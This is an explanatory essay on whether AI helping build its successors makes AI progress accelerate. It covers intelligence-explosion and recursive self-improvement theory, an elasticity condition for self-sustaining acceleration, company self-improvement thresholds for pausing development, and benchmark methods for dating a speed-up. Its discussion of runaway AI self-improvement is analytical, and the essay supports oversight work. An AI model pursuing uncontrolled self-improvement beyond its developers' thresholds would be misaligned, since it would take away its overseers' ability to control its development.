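# Testing whether AI that helps build its successors makes AI progress accelerate

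## AI systems that help build their successors

AI companies now use their existing AI systems to help build the next ones. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the company's Claude models write more than four fifths of the code its engineers merge, and some of that work goes into making later Claude models. OpenAI published a similar account, *Research acceleration*, in September 2026. A successor cycle is one round of this process, in which existing AI systems help produce a more capable one that then helps in the next round.

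If AI systems help build their successors, progress could accelerate, because a better AI does better research, which produces an even better AI. But the AI's contribution may be too small for this to happen, or each improvement may be harder to find than the last. AI companies have also been hiring researchers and buying chips, which would speed up progress even without help from AI. Judging between these possibilities requires knowing how developers build a model and what they put into it.

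### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Anthropic divides the work of building one into engineering (writing the code, setting up the machines, overseeing the training) and research (deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). In daily work, the two overlap.

The work starts with research ideas, such as a change to the design of the network or a different mix of training text. AI helps least here, and Anthropic reports that Claude still falls well short of skilled people at choosing goals. The next step, turning the idea into code, has changed most. An engineer can now give Claude a loosely described problem and let it find the method. An automated Claude reviewer also reads each proposed change to the codebase. Anthropic ran this reviewer over its old code and found that it would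 have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its public chat service.

Researchers usually run experiments on small models first, because a full-size training run is too expensive for an untested idea. Anthropic says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running an experiment that someone else has specified. Anthropic is evaluating its own product, but a large gain on this kind of task is easy to believe because the goal and the measure of success are fixed in advance.

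Developers also need data. They collect and filter text, code and images, and they write large numbers of practice tasks. Existing models help sort the documents and draft the tasks.

In pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage for many models, software repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next piece of text well. The run uses thousands of chips, and things break. Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer asked Claude to investigate, and in about two hours it isolated the one obscure setting responsible. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days of work.

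The model is then trained with reinforcement learning. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) explains the variant that has mattered most lately, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem whose answer a program can check, and when the answer is right, training makes the model more likely to produce similar text. Salvaggio credits this method with much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics. He also cautions that because code is easy to check, a model's skill at coding is weak evidence of its skill at work that no program can check. Choosing a research direction is an example of such work.

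The last step is evaluation, in which the developer runs the new model on benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) and looks for failures and dangerous abilities. Models now do part of the marking. Anthropic, for instance, uses one Claude to decide whether another Claude succeeded in a coding session. This saves a lot of labour, but the marking model will miss errors that come from a blind spot both models share.

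### Assisted and autonomous research

AI can take part in building its successor as a tool, as a worker that people delegate whole tasks to, or as the sole builder. People often fail to distinguish these roles in public debate.

A researcher who uses AI as a tool still does the job but finishes some steps faster. Anthropic says that between 2023 and 2025 its staff asked chatbots for short pieces of code and pasted them into their editors. The coding agents that came next were much better tools because they could edit entire files and run the code they had written.

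Delegation begins when a person sets the question and the AI carries out the whole task. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, the company defines this as a system that carries out clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes people deciding what needs doing and several agents each taking a bounded piece of the work.

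Anthropic's best example of delegated research dates from April 2026, when it gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week or so. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

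Salvaggio's essay describes a test in which AI agents did less well. Researchers took questions from other people's unpublished submissions to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and gave them to AI agents that had not seen the papers. The papers' human authors then graded the results. The agents coped with the engineering but did badly at the rest. They made poor use of feedback and kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed. The most likely reason for the difference is that the agents working on Anthropic's problem had a number to raise, whereas those working on the conference questions had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer.

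Nobody has publicly shown an AI that builds its successor alone. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute RAND, finds that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in May that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. OpenAI aims to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, though it is unclear from that term alone how much people would still direct it.

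AI progress can accelerate before AI systems are fully autonomous. Anthropic argues that even if Claude never learns to choose good research directions, each person who chooses them can direct far more work than before. That seems right, but people can only direct and check so much work. Anthropic has already reached that limit, as human review became the bottleneck when Claude produced more code.

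### From the "intelligence explosion" to "recursive self-improvement"

Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, described the idea long before such systems existed, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

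The first steps of Good's argument are nearly true by definition, but the last is a claim about quantities, and Good gave no numbers for it. Suppose each machine designs a better one, but each improvement is half as large as the one before and takes just as long to find. The machines would then keep improving forever without passing a fixed ceiling. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection in economists' terms, arguing that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some input that the machine cannot supply holds up the loop.

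The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. Cunningham and colleagues credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, with popularising and perhaps coining it. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used it to define a "seed AI", a program designed to understand and improve itself. He thought the most likely outcome, and the one to plan for, was that a single such program would rise to superintelligence extremely fast. His essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008) argued that a process that is good at improving other processes should either flatline or "FOOM", his word for a sudden explosion, once someone turns it on itself. He thought steady progress at roughly human speed was extremely unlikely.

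That essay belonged to a long public argument with the economist Robin Hanson, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, later collected as a book. Hanson expected improvements to accumulate gradually. At one point Yudkowsky put his own idea as a change of equation. Ordinarily capability y follows some path over time, y = F(t). With recursion, the level already reached sets the speed of further improvement:

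dy/dt = F(y)

He granted that this does not guarantee acceleration. If F is flat, y rises at a constant rate, and if F falls as y rises, progress slows down. A compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, can optimise itself, but it gets faster only once, and repeating the process brings no further gain. Hanson answered that it was an open question which AI systems would have the explosive kind of equation. The question is still open, and much of the current work on the subject tries to estimate the shape of F from data.

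Yudkowsky pictured a program that rewrites its own code. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) kept that picture but also required the software to get better at improving itself. He asked what "self" refers to once the software has replaced all of its original code. That question has since become harder. A company with thousands of employees and a great many chips trains each new Claude model, and the old model helps with the work but does not rewrite itself. If anything improves itself in this process, it is the company together with its models.

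By 2026 the phrase "recursive self-improvement" was widely used but had no single meaning. In May Axios applied it to AI that helps speed up AI research, and Anthropic said it saw early signs of this. About four weeks later, in June, Anthropic reserved the phrase for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and added that "we are not there yet". Sarma and colleagues use it for AI systems that contribute to their own improvement, which is closer to the May usage. In September OpenAI wrote of "RSI" without spelling out the abbreviation, as the programmer Willison (2026) noticed that day. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules that same weekend.

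*RSI Is the New AGI*, a June 2026 article, quotes Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school, who saw some navel-gazing, some marketing and a lot of sincere belief in Anthropic's account.

Cunningham and colleagues sort the uses of the phrase by what each requires. Some require only that a technology contribute to its own improvement, which nearly every technology in human history has done. Computers, for example, have helped design computers for decades. Other uses require a technology to automate all of its own improvement, which none does yet. Others require feedback or acceleration, whether or not people remain involved. A system could fully automate its own improvement and still improve more and more slowly, while a company that keeps people in charge could make faster progress every year. Cunningham and colleagues therefore drop the phrase and ask about self-sustaining acceleration,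 meaning progress that would keep getting faster even if no input from outside the AI grew. This can be written as a mathematical condition and checked against data.

### What goes into a model besides AI

Four things from outside feed AI development, and all of them can grow while the AI's own ability stays the same.

Human labour is the work of researchers, engineers, and the people who write and check training material. Data is what the model learns from, including tasks with checkable answers. Capital is money, which mostly buys the other inputs, so adding a company's spending to its chips and staff counts the same thing twice.

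The remaining input is compute, meaning computation on specialised chips. Developers use it for three purposes. Training compute goes into the run that produces a model. Experimental compute goes into testing research ideas, many of which don't work. Research inference compute goes into running the AI systems that do research ("inference" means using a model after its training). All three can use the same chips, so a company that runs ten thousand research agents has to buy more chips or leave fewer for everything else.

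Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so it doubles when a new method reaches the same level with half the compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. They call this a simple yardstick. It leaves out what a model can do beyond predicting text, and it ignores that some methods help only in very large training runs.

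AI that does research can change this quantity directly by finding better methods. In the core feedback loop, better methods produce a more capable AI for the same compute, and that AI may find further methods.

### Why fast progress does not settle the question

Suppose a developer trains a new model with ten times the compute of the last one, using methods three times as efficient. By the definition above, the result matches what the old methods would have given with thirty times the compute. The factor of ten came from buying and running more chips. The factor of three came from research, but the research may have gone well because the developer had hired twice as many researchers, had more chips for experiments, or had AI systems that had become good at research. The new model's test scores would be the same in each case.

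This is roughly the situation at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, where staff, chips, funds and data all grew over the same years in which their models improved and began to help with research. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's value at almost $1 trillion in June, and Salvaggio reports that by November the company was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion in its first public sale of shares. A company worth that much can raise a great deal of money for chips and people, although its valuation does not measure what it spends.

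Anthropic cites public benchmarks to show that models are improving faster, but acknowledges that benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, which requires evidence from inside the companies. Little of that evidence is public. Sarma and colleagues find no systematic reporting on how much research AI has automated, how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs, or how many improvements began as an AI's idea. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, has since tried to estimate AI's share at Anthropic from inside the company, with substantial uncertainty. Even with full access, nobody can observe how Anthropic in 2026 would perform with the same people, chips, money and data but without Claude, which is the comparison that matters.

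## Stating the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration

Nobody can run Anthropic without Claude, so Cunningham and colleagues make the comparison in a mathematical model. They hold the outside inputs constant and work out whether AI progress would still accelerate.

Their exact definition of self-sustaining acceleration uses algorithmic efficiency, A. The growth rate of A is (dA/dt)/A, its increase per unit of time as a proportion of its current level. Acceleration is self-sustaining if this growth rate is higher when A is higher, while outside inputs stay the same.

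Dividing by A makes this a measure of proportional growth. Suppose a developer raises its efficiency from 1 to 2 in one year and from 2 to 3.5 in the next. The second increase is larger, but the growth rate falls from 100% to 75%, so by this definition progress slows. A proportional measure suits AI because scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, have risen roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute. If better algorithms work like extra compute, each doubling of efficiency adds about the same number of points.

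### The Jones model

The starting point is a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. New ideas depend on how much labour goes into finding them and on the ideas people have already found. Applied to AI research, the model is often written as

dA/dt = L^λ × A^φ

where L is research labour. The exponents are elasticities, so 1% more labour brings λ% more improvement per year, and 1% higher efficiency brings φ% more. λ may be below 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

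φ can be positive or negative. Earlier discoveries may help, since a cheaper way to train models lets researchers test more ideas on the same chips. They may also leave less to find, because people tend to pick the easy improvements first.

In the Jones model, if φ is 0, a research team of constant size adds the same amount to A every year, which is a shrinking proportion of the total. If φ is 0.5, the team adds more each year, but the proportion still shrinks. If φ is 1, the team improves A by the same percentage every year. That percentage rises only if φ is greater than 1, so this is the model's condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

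In industries from farming to semiconductors, φ has been well below 1, according to work by Bloom and colleagues (2020) that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Those industries therefore needed ever more research effort to keep growing at a steady rate. Historical estimates for software and AI algorithms also put φ below 1, but they are less certain. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods by Ege Erdil and colleagues, warns that statistical techniques alone cannot overcome poor measurement or doubt about whether the model is right.

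### Adding the core feedback loop

Jones's model has no AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues add them by having algorithmic efficiency, A, and training compute determine AI capability, C, which then joins human labour as an input to research. A rise in A now affects further improvements both directly, through φ, and indirectly, through better AI. The indirect effect is the core feedback loop.

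The strength of the core loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose that 1% more efficiency raises capability by 2%, and that 1% more capability raises the yearly rate of improvement by 0.15%. A 1% rise in efficiency then raises the rate of improvement by 2 × 0.15 = 0.3% through better AI. The scale used to measure capability doesn't affect this result, because a scale that doubled the 2% would halve the 0.15%.

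Adding the two routes gives the total elasticity, E:

E = φ + (elasticity of capability to efficiency) × (elasticity of new improvements to capability)

With φ at 0.5 and the core loop at 0.3, E is 0.8.

The condition follows in one step. The growth rate is dA/dt divided by A. When A rises by 1%, dA/dt rises by E%, so the growth rate changes by about (E − 1)%. With outside inputs fixed, it therefore rises only if

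E > 1

In the example, E is 0.8, so progress slows down even though AI is helping to build better AI. If AI became more useful in research, so that 1% more capability brought 0.35% more improvement, the core loop would have a strength of 0.7 and E would be 1.2. For progress to accelerate, the core loop's strength must be greater than the difference between φ and 1. If good ideas ran out so quickly that φ was −1, the core loop would need a strength of more than 2.

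Training compute and all other outside inputs have to stay fixed in this calculation. A developer who buys more chips can train a more capable model, which may do better research, but that gain started with the purchase. Chips that a company buys with revenue from its AI are harder to classify.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that the relation between people, AI and compute in research is poorly understood, but that applying this condition requires only the elasticities, not the full equation for AI research. By their rough calculation, the loop is currently below the threshold but getting stronger.

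### What the condition means for doubling times

If E is constant, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1−E) times as long as the one before, because doubling A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(E−1) and the time to double is inversely proportional to the growth rate. The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes 12 months and outside inputs never change.

| | E = 0.8 | E = 1 | E = 1.2 |
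|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling compared with the last | 15% longer | the same | 13% shorter |
| Second doubling | 13.8 months | 12 months | 10.4 months |
| Sixth doubling | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Eleventh doubling | 48 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| First ten doublings together | 242 months | 120 months | 70 months |
| All doublings together | no limit | no limit | about 93 months |

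Cunningham and colleagues describe growth with E below 1 as "fizzling out", though efficiency never stops doubling in this example. E = 1 is a knife-edge case because it requires the two routes to add up to exactly 1. Above 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. With E at 1.2, all the doublings together take 12 ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 93 months.

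The second doubling differs by less than two months between neighbouring columns, a difference that would be very hard to detect in real data. By the sixth doubling, one case is four times as fast as another.

Even if the condition is met, dramatic change may not come soon, because the timing depends heavily on how far E is above 1. All the doublings together would take about 29 years with E at 1.05, but 41 months with E at 1.5. An estimate that only places E above 1 therefore leaves most of the practical question open.

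### Steady growth and one-off jumps

Exponential growth has a constant growth rate, so it is not accelerating by the definition above, though people often use "exponential" to mean runaway growth. It can occur even when E is below 1. With E at 0.8, a developer could keep every doubling at 12 months by adding 15% more research labour each year, provided that twice as many researchers make improvements twice as fast. Growth stays steady in the Jones model for the same reason, with a growing number of researchers making up for ideas that get harder to find.

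Growth in outside inputs can also produce a real acceleration. If the same developer increased its labour by 30% each year while E stayed at 0.8, the doubling time would fall over five years from 12 months to about eight, and eventually level off at a little over six. Once the hiring stopped, each doubling would again take longer than the last. AI companies have recently added people and chips far faster than 30% a year, so a rising pace at one of them is weak evidence that E is above 1.

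A better tool can also raise the pace just once. Suppose a company introduces AI assistants that immediately double its research output, and E is 0.8 afterwards. The next doubling of efficiency takes six months instead of 12. Each later doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, and after about 40 months the doubling time is back at 12 months. Yudkowsky's self-optimising compiler is an extreme example of such a one-time gain.

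Even if E is below 1, a one-off jump can still be enormous. If the assistants raised research output tenfold, efficiency would rise by a factor of 100,000 in the six years or so before the doubling time returned to 12 months, compared with a factor of about 25 without them. The larger figure is probably unrealistic, since it assumes that there are that many improvements to find.

### Full automation and the intelligence explosion

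Cunningham and colleagues call research automatable when AI can, on its own, make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. A company might still employ people for this work because of regulation or because it is slow to change its habits.

Even complete automation doesn't guarantee that E is above 1. It would remove human labour from the equation and probably make new improvements more sensitive to AI capability, but φ could still be too low for the two routes to add up to more than 1. E can exceed 1 even while a fixed number of people do essential work, if each improvement in AI raises their productivity enough.

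The loosest use of "recursive self-improvement" means only that the core loop in the model has a strength above zero. Other uses require acceleration, which means that E is above 1, or full autonomy, which means that research no longer needs human labour.

OpenAI later defined RSI, in an update with data up to October 2026, as "the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems". This is the loosest use of the term. A developer could meet this definition with E far below 1, and OpenAI says in the same update that people are still central to its research.

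Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI capability reaching infinity in finite time. If E is constant and above 1, algorithmic efficiency reaches infinity in finite time, and so does capability if it keeps rising in proportion to efficiency. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the 93 months in the example are best read as a limit on how long the equation can stay accurate.

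Growth can also accelerate forever without any such date. Suppose the pace starts at one doubling a year and each doubling adds 0.1 doublings a year to the pace. The first ten doublings would take about seven years, the first hundred about 24 and the first thousand about 46. The pace never stops rising, but efficiency is finite at every moment. E stays above 1 but approaches 1 over time.

Good's "unquestionably" would be justified only if E were sure to be above 1. If E is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, even if machines do all the designing. To rule out this slowdown, Good would have needed to argue that better machines gain research ability faster than the remaining ideas get harder. That could be true, but it doesn't follow from machines being better designers than people.

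Good can be read more charitably as claiming only that human intelligence would be left far behind. A large one-off jump could do that with E below 1, and people living through it might reasonably call it an explosion. That reading makes his conclusion more plausible, though still not certain.

### Why the condition can hold for a while and then fail

Real elasticities change as research advances. AI is better at some parts of the work than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts", periods of rapid progress that last until the parts AI has not improved become bottlenecks.

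Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using 50 units of compute, and that AI can improve only the second. A tenfold efficiency gain in the second process cuts the total from 100 units to 55, and another tenfold gain cuts it to 50.5. Because the first process always uses 50 units, overall efficiency can never quite double, however much AI improves the second. At the start, a 1% improvement in the second process raises overall efficiency by about 0.5%, but after the first tenfold gain it adds only about 0.09%. The feedback may have been strong enough for acceleration at first, but improving the second process has weakened it.

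Some algorithms also have little room to improve. A kernel is a small program that carries out a basic calculation on a chip. If it already runs at 50% of the chip's maximum efficiency, it can become at most twice as efficient. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may still improve much further.

AI may help most with improvements that take few resources to test, such as making an existing model run faster, and less with new network designs, which take far more to test. If the easily tested improvements also offer less total gain, early acceleration would be a poor guide to later progress. Shortages of compute, data or human judgement could also weaken the feedback loop.

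The loop can also get stronger. Cunningham and colleagues think the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. This is hard to dispute, since GPT-2 was of little use to researchers. E could therefore exceed 1 next year even if an estimate below 1 was correct for past data. In a note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the paper's nine authors, say they don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

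Efficiency can accelerate even when capability does not. This can happen if each further gain in efficiency adds less to capability, for example because capability is approaching a ceiling. Suppose E is 1.2, but each 1% rise in efficiency lowers the elasticity of capability to efficiency by 0.3%. Subtracting 0.3 from 1.2 leaves 0.9, which is below 1, so capability growth slows even as efficiency growth speeds up.

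Cunningham and colleagues apply this to the difference between narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, and broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capabilities are part of the core loop. AI's ability to improve algorithms might therefore accelerate while its ability to do most other work rose slowly, perhaps because the other work depends on data that are hard to obtain. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. Anyone who claims that AI progress is accelerating should say which kind of progress they mean.

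### The thresholds that AI companies use

AI companies have thresholds for how far AI may speed up AI research before they take further precautions. Anthropic's threshold is two years of progress in one year, measured against the pace in its reference period. In October 2026, METR assessed whether Anthropic had crossed it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles severe risks from its models, has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what they had in 2024. Once a model reaches High, OpenAI must have stricter security controls.

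A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level when it can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research and development. Either of two signs is enough. One is an AI agent that does the work of a research scientist at a superhuman level. The other is a model that causes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its model o1 to o3, which would take about four weeks at that pace. At the Critical level, OpenAI would have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

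None of these thresholds tests whether E is above 1. High concerns the uplift at one time, which a single good product could provide. OpenAI says reaching High suggests self-improvement "may be beginning to accelerate", but a large uplift today could equally be a one-off jump. The first sign of Critical concerns what an AI can do, and the second concerns the size of a speed-up. If E were exactly 1, one fivefold jump in research output would keep the pace at five times its old level indefinitely, without further acceleration.

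A self-sustaining acceleration could also run for years before it reached these thresholds. In the example with E at 1.2, the pace doubles after about 46 months and reaches five times its initial value after about 74. A company that waited for a speed-up of 5 before acting would have only about 19 of the 93 months left, compared with about 47 if it acted at a speed-up of 2.

*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes a similar complaint. It calculates that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before the fivefold speed-up had lasted long enough to count, and prefers Anthropic's factor of 2. It also objects that OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement precisely or stated how many months "several" is. These objections are reasonable. The essay proposes halting development when a model can succeed half the time at tasks that would take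 a skilled person two months, as measured by an independent body. That would be easier to check than OpenAI's wording, but a model could reach this ability threshold whether progress was speeding up or slowing down.

OpenAI reports its ratings in system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) states that none of the three models in that family reached High for self-improvement. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) includes a section on the tests OpenAI uses to assess that level. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card as rating GPT-6.2 Astra High and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol below High.

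If the quotation is accurate, OpenAI's best released model crossed a fixed level of usefulness to researchers within about four months. That is evidence of how much AI now contributes. Calculating how strong the feedback is would require two measurements that a High rating doesn't provide: how much more research OpenAI gets done with one model than with its predecessor, and how much more capable the newer model is.

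## Measuring the pace of improvement and dating a change in it

To measure how much more capable a new model is than its predecessor, researchers need a scale that covers both. A single benchmark rarely lasts long enough, because models soon solve nearly all of it, leaving better models little room to score higher. The ECI and METR's time horizon are meant to last longer. Algorithmic efficiency is more closely related to the condition E > 1, but it is much harder to measure.

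### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, maintains the index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They give each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, and predict every score with one equation:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer search finds the values that best reproduce the actual results. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared if other models link the benchmarks they took. The equation doesn't fix the scale's zero point or unit size, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

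A single number cannot fully describe a model. For example, Ho and colleagues' equation predicts too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a coding benchmark and too high a score for several Claude models on a benchmark that involves images. The mix of benchmarks also leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and it keeps changing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced in July that seven more benchmarks had been added to the index. The method tends to overestimate the difficulty of new benchmarks, since few models have yet done well on them. A small change in the measured pace could therefore come from the benchmarks rather than from a change in AI progress.

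### Time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure. METR's current set has 228 tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier, and a program scores each attempt. METR also times software engineers on the tasks, usually over about four attempts per task, and averages the times of the successful attempts. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

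The AI then attempts each task several times. METR fits a curve for p, the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

The time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, so log₂(t) = a/b. If a is 6 and b is 1, the horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes. Neither figure is how long an AI can work unattended, since a model with a 64-minute horizon might finish a task of that length in five minutes.

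Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. But when they estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to minutes, the rescaled results were almost identical to METR's. So the chart seems to be a good guide to ability on METR's tasks, even where the figures in minutes are doubtful.

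A harsher critique, *How to game the METR plot*, argues that the steady trend follows almost automatically from the shape of the fitted curve, because METR adds only models that it expects to advance the frontier. The choice of models is a fair concern, but the fit doesn't use release dates, so the mathematics doesn't force horizons to double at regular intervals.

### Algorithmic efficiency

Ho and colleagues also use their capability scores to estimate efficiency. They write capability as

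C = k × log(F) + b

where F is training compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compare models of different sizes that share a training recipe, namely three generations of Meta's Llama models. They can then calculate b for any other model whose training compute they know. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

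With their average k of 0.168 and a yearly Δb of 0.297, efficiency grows about sixfold a year. But this estimate depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 models imply fourfold growth and the Llama 3.1 models twentyfold, and the full range runs from no improvement to a factor of 50. The method also assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. A range this wide would hide a doubling in the growth rate of efficiency, so people looking for a change of pace mostly use the ECI and time horizons.

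### Why acceleration depends on the scale

Suppose a model's time horizon is one hour and doubles every four months. After a year it is 8 hours, and after two years 64. The horizon doubles three times in each year, so it would form a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic axis. Measured in hours, though, the gain is 7 in the first year and 56 in the second, which looks like a steep acceleration.

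Anyone who reports an acceleration therefore has to explain why equal steps on their scale should count as equal progress. The best argument for the ECI is that it rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so a steady number of points per year corresponds to steady percentage growth in compute and efficiency combined. If the points come faster while compute grows at its old rate, efficiency must be growing faster than before.

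Some of this justification also applies to the logarithm of the time horizon, because Ho and colleagues found that a straight line fits its relationship with their capability score fairly well (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit).

The essay *General capability and capabilities generally* compares the ECI to IQ. A step from 115 to 130 in IQ is not really the same gain in intelligence as a step from 85 to 100, and modelling assumptions likewise set the spacing of the ECI. This is true, and relating the index to compute only partly addresses the problem. That relation shows how much compute a one-point gain takes, but a point could still be more useful at one level than at another to someone who uses the model for research.

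### Fitting a break

The usual way to look for a change of pace is to fit a line that may bend once:

y = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

The bend comes at time τ. The pace is b before it and b + c afterwards, so the speed-up is (b + c)/b.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* applied this to 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, fitting the line only to the 17 that had set a new record on the ECI. Of the 5,000 dates tried for the bend, 8 April 2024 gave the smallest errors. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 afterwards. Epoch AI describes this as a 90% acceleration, though the two slopes give 85%. In 90% of random resamples of the data, the later slope was between 1.3 and 3.1 times the earlier one. The date of the bend was between March 2023 and August 2024, also in 90% of resamples.

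Choosing the date after seeing the data can make noise look like a real change. Every noisy series has some date at which adding a bend improves the fit, and a search through 5,000 dates will find it. Epoch AI allowed for this by using two standard scores that penalise a model for extra parameters. The line with a bend still scored better than the straight line in 90% of the resamples on one score and in about 80% on the other.

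Those figures are less reassuring than they seem. Ho and colleagues tested a similar procedure on simulated data in which progress never accelerated, and it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. In simulations where the pace did double, it usually detected the change within two or three months. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for closer study. On real data, their procedure also dated the change to April 2024, with a 1.95-fold speed-up, but it used much of the same data as Epoch AI's analysis, so the result is hardly independent confirmation.

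A better safeguard is to name the date in advance, or to judge each curve by how well it predicts later results. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used the second method. It fitted eight curves to the early part of each series, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity in finite time, and checked their predictions for the following months. Curves with some acceleration predicted better than a constant pace on the ECI, on METR's time horizon and on a combined mathematics index, which is stronger evidence than the bent line alone.

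The fourth measure came from WeirdML, a benchmark that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line did best on this measure. This may mean progress sped up mainly on the kinds of task developers train for, but the series covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so it could easily miss a change.

None of this shows whether the pace rose once or is still rising. Several of the curved lines predicted about equally well, and Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. Fitting a bent line also assumes a sudden change, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI's web article about the paper, notes that a real acceleration might be more gradual.

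### What changed in 2024

The usual explanation for the acceleration is the arrival of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them with a lot of reinforcement learning. In Epoch AI's comparison, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit all three accelerating measures best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

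The dates don't fit perfectly, because OpenAI released o1-preview, the first such model, in September 2024, five months after the bend. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* raises this objection and adds that several models without a chain of reasoning already lie on the faster trend.

Part of the gap may come from the fitting method. The bent line has to be continuous, so it cannot represent a sudden jump. If reasoning models brought a 3-point jump in September as well as the steeper slope, the new line would meet the old one about five months earlier, in April. A jump doesn't explain why earlier models were already on the faster trend. But "reasoning models" is a loose label for several changes that came within a few months of each other, including more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, and some of these changes may have started helping before o1-preview.

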